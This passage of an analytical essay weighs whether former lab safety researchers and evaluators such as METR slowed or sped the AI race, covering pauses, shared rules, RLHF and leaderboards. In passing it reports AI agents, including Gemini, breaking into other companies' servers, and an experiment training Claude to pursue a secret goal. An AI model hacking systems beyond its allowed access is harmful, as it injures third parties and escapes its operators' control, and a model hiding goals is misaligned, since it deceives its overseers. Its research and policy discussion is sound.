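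The delay came eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, so it could not have worried investors before the sale. METR's finding that the pace had doubled may have encouraged the decision. But Amodei had been calling for a slowdown since September, and Anthropic had much of METR's evidence before METR did.

At 0.2 points a month, a six-week delay (about 1.4 months) would be worth 0.28 points if the whole industry waited, nearly a quarter of the 1.2 needed in the example. One company's delay is worth less because the other companies' work and Anthropic's smaller experiments continue.

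Former OpenAI researchers may deserve some indirect credit. Companies test models for unauthorised behaviour partly because people like Barnes spent years showing them how. But the companies also had their own safety teams, and by 2026 any competent developer would have wanted such tests after its agents had hacked someone else's servers.

### Shared rules

A rule that binds every company would be worth more than one company's pause. The documented success is the responsible scaling policy, which spread from METR and Anthropic to other companies and then into law. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that similar policies at rival companies don't prove that Anthropic raised their standards, since they all faced the same pressure from regulators. METR's influence beyond Anthropic is uncertain for the same reason.

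The next rule people want is a limit on the speed of progress, which would be much harder to check. The New Indian Express piece compares it with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. A data centre training a more powerful AI looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions, so inspectors would have to go inside to check that a company was obeying a speed limit.

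In eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR came closer than anyone else has to measuring how much AI research has sped up. But its estimated range is too wide to use for enforcing a speed limit, since a company accused of going too fast would cite the low end.

OpenAI has offered another measure by publishing how well its base models predict text. Zarkesh calls this a real olive branch, because companies guard those figures and OpenAI had no promise that its rivals would publish theirs. But prediction scores are only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, since they don't reflect later training or safeguards. A limit based on them might also suit OpenAI better than Anthropic. Zarkesh expects every mechanism to involve judgment calls, even with outside evaluators, so each company would still have to trust the others to honor the spirit of the deal.

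The commentator describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that helps show when evaluators could be useful. It models a race between two players and finds four outcomes, depending on factors such as the leader's head start and how much the winner gains. In one outcome both pause willingly, and in another both race. In "Trust", both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. Evaluators are most valuable in this case because they can show each side that the other has stopped. In "Subversion", the laggard sprints when the leader pauses, and good inspection only confirms this. The laggard stops when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, so evidence about the danger would help more than evidence of compliance.

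OpenAI and Anthropic look like a case of Trust, judging by what their leaders say. The commentator thinks Amodei treats China as a case of Subversion. If so, METR's work could help American companies reach an agreement, but it might do much less about China, the competitor they cite most often as a reason not to slow down.

### Public pressure

By September 2026 the people building AI were publicly asking for limits. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who thought they couldn't safely slow down alone and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain everyone. Fortune (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, favoured both voluntary steps and binding rules. Coxon's posts about leaving Anthropic reached more than 100 million people overnight.

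The nonprofits deserve little of the credit for this. Coxon and Pachocki worked at the companies, and they had a series of break-ins by AI agents to talk about. Journalists applied pressure too. According to KTVU, Google did not disclose that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies until the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Kokotajlo's stand over his exit agreement probably did make it easier for people like Coxon to speak.

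Pressure has changed what executives say faster than it has changed the law. President Trump dismissed fear of AI as a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's essay, and the accord that companies signed at the White House later that month is voluntary. Fortune notes that companies selling shares to the public face pressure that doesn't depend on the president, because they must describe their risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones, and shareholders can sue over a misleading description.

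### RLHF and the ChatGPT boom

Some of the people now trying to restrain the race may have helped start it. Chatbots trained with RLHF, the method Christiano worked on at OpenAI, reached hundreds of millions of people. In his 2023 post, he considered whether the research had done more harm than good and decided it hadn't.

One of his reasons was that researchers can't make much progress on hard alignment problems before solving the easy ones in practice. He also argued that other people would have developed RLHF soon anyway, and that simpler methods, such as training a model on examples of good conversations, worked nearly as well. He thought holding the technique back would also have hidden how capable models were, making progress slower at first and then more abrupt. In a footnote added later, he guessed that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020,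 but not the top ten, and that he had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, and that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. He also rejected the argument that others would have done it anyway. Between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, he wrote, the only other company focused on capabilities that had built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which had many of the same people.

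Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a free-standing chatbot anyone could easily use, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He argued that they would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. The argument over $10 billion was partly a misunderstanding. Habryka meant an increase of 2–5% in total AI investment, which he put at $200–500 billion, and Christiano was happy to accept that.

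Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how long not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI. Christiano estimated one to four weeks, while Habryka's figure was closer to 8–16 weeks. At 0.2 points a month, four weeks comes to about 0.2 points and sixteen weeks to about 0.7. Even 0.7 points is well below the 1.2 points in the example, and RLHF is responsible for only part of that 0.7.

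Microsoft's Bing chatbot provided new evidence soon afterwards. It was erratic and hostile, and it seemed to outsiders that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka thought this showed that the next best method couldn't produce a sellable product. That would be strong evidence against Christiano's claim about simpler methods, but it rests on a guess about how Microsoft trained the chatbot.

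Christiano thought the better argument that the work did harm was that people worried about safety had helped to train language models at all. He also admitted that he had expected techniques that build on RLHF, such as debate between AIs, to start working on much smaller models, and that he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. OpenAI's safety researchers could therefore have worked on something else while others developed RLHF.

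RLHF probably sped up commercial AI somewhat, more plausibly by weeks than by months. But Christiano did his work on RLHF before he left OpenAI, so the speedup counts against his career as a whole, not against his decision to leave for a nonprofit.

### Scoreboards and seals of approval

Work that these researchers did after leaving could also intensify the race. METR's time-horizon chart compares each new model with its rivals, so customers and investors can read it as a ranking. This gives a company that wants to look like the leader a reason to train its models for long autonomous tasks, which also matter for automated AI research. A similar objection to Kokotajlo's forecasts is that they encourage the race they describe.

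There is no well-known case of a company rushing out a model to top METR's chart. Companies also had many other leaderboards to compete on, and could make plenty of money from agents that can work for hours. METR's chart probably changed how people describe progress more than how fast it happens. A closer look at a company's methods carries the more specific danger of helping its rivals. If Sam McCandlish's defence of Anthropic's redactions, reported by ETV Bharat, is right, the evidence that would make METR's reports easiest to check is also the kind that rivals could use.

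Evaluations can also make a dangerous activity look respectable. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator who makes a similar charge against Anthropic. He accepts that its staff are sincerely worried, but says that if even they build AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". The same argument applies to evaluators. A company that can say METR tested its model may reassure people who would otherwise have asked whether it should have built the model.

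METR tries to prevent this by stating what it didn't test. According to Tom's Guide, its summary on Claude Opus 5.5 explicitly leaves out whether the model follows its intended goals and constraints. Careful readers will notice, but a customer who sees METR's name in a press report may not. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are a better defence, since a company gets little reassurance from an evaluator that calls the company's report inadequate. The risk is greater when an agreement lets the company choose the questions, the staff and the redactions.

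### Do the two groups need each other?

Some of the nonprofits' benefit may depend on the spin-out labs, which the calculation so far has counted as a harm. Evaluators can't study a company's internal models unless the company gives them access, and Anthropic has been one of the most willing to do so. It adopted the first responsible scaling policy and tested Claude with Barnes's team in 2023. For METR's study of acceleration, two of Anthropic's best-informed researchers on the subject met METR's staff frequently and collected data for them. In his September essay, Amodei named METR as a suitable embedded evaluator.

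If Anthropic had never existed, METR might have had less access and AVERI fewer examples to build on. In that case, Anthropic's founders would deserve some credit for what METR achieves. If a quarter of the nonprofits' effect in the example depended on Anthropic (also an invented figure), then 0.3 of the 1.2 points of risk they removed would have remained without it, and the net risk Anthropic adds would fall from 1.2 points to 0.9.

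Evaluators' dependence on a spin-out lab is easy to exaggerate. OpenAI had let Barnes's team test GPT-4, so METR had a way to get access without one. CAISI and UK AISI are backed by governments, and METR needed no permission for some of its evaluations of Chinese models. An evaluator also doesn't need its host company to lead the race, and Zvi says of safety examples generally that second place would be enough.

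Anthropic's founders built a company because they believed that leading on safety requires building advanced models, a view described in Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. In 2023, for example, researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue a secret goal to test whether ordinary safety training would remove it. A nonprofit without its own large model would have struggled to run that experiment at the time.

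On this view, safety researchers outside the companies will never have the resources to keep up. The difference in funding supports that claim. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, about 8,000 times CAISI's annual budget of $10 million. ARC has five full-time researchers, and AVERI hoped for $13 million over two years. Tom's Guide cites an estimate from the film *The AI Doc* that more than 20,000 people work on AGI and fewer than 200 on safety. The safety figure looks too low, since UK AISI alone has more than 100 technical staff, but the gap would still be huge if the true number were several times higher.

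The gap matters most for research that needs large models, and least for checking what companies claim. The monitoring pilot at OpenAI needed only two outsiders, and adding more people would not have made up for a lack of access. One person can also make a difference more easily in a small field than among 20,000 people, which is part of the case for leaving.
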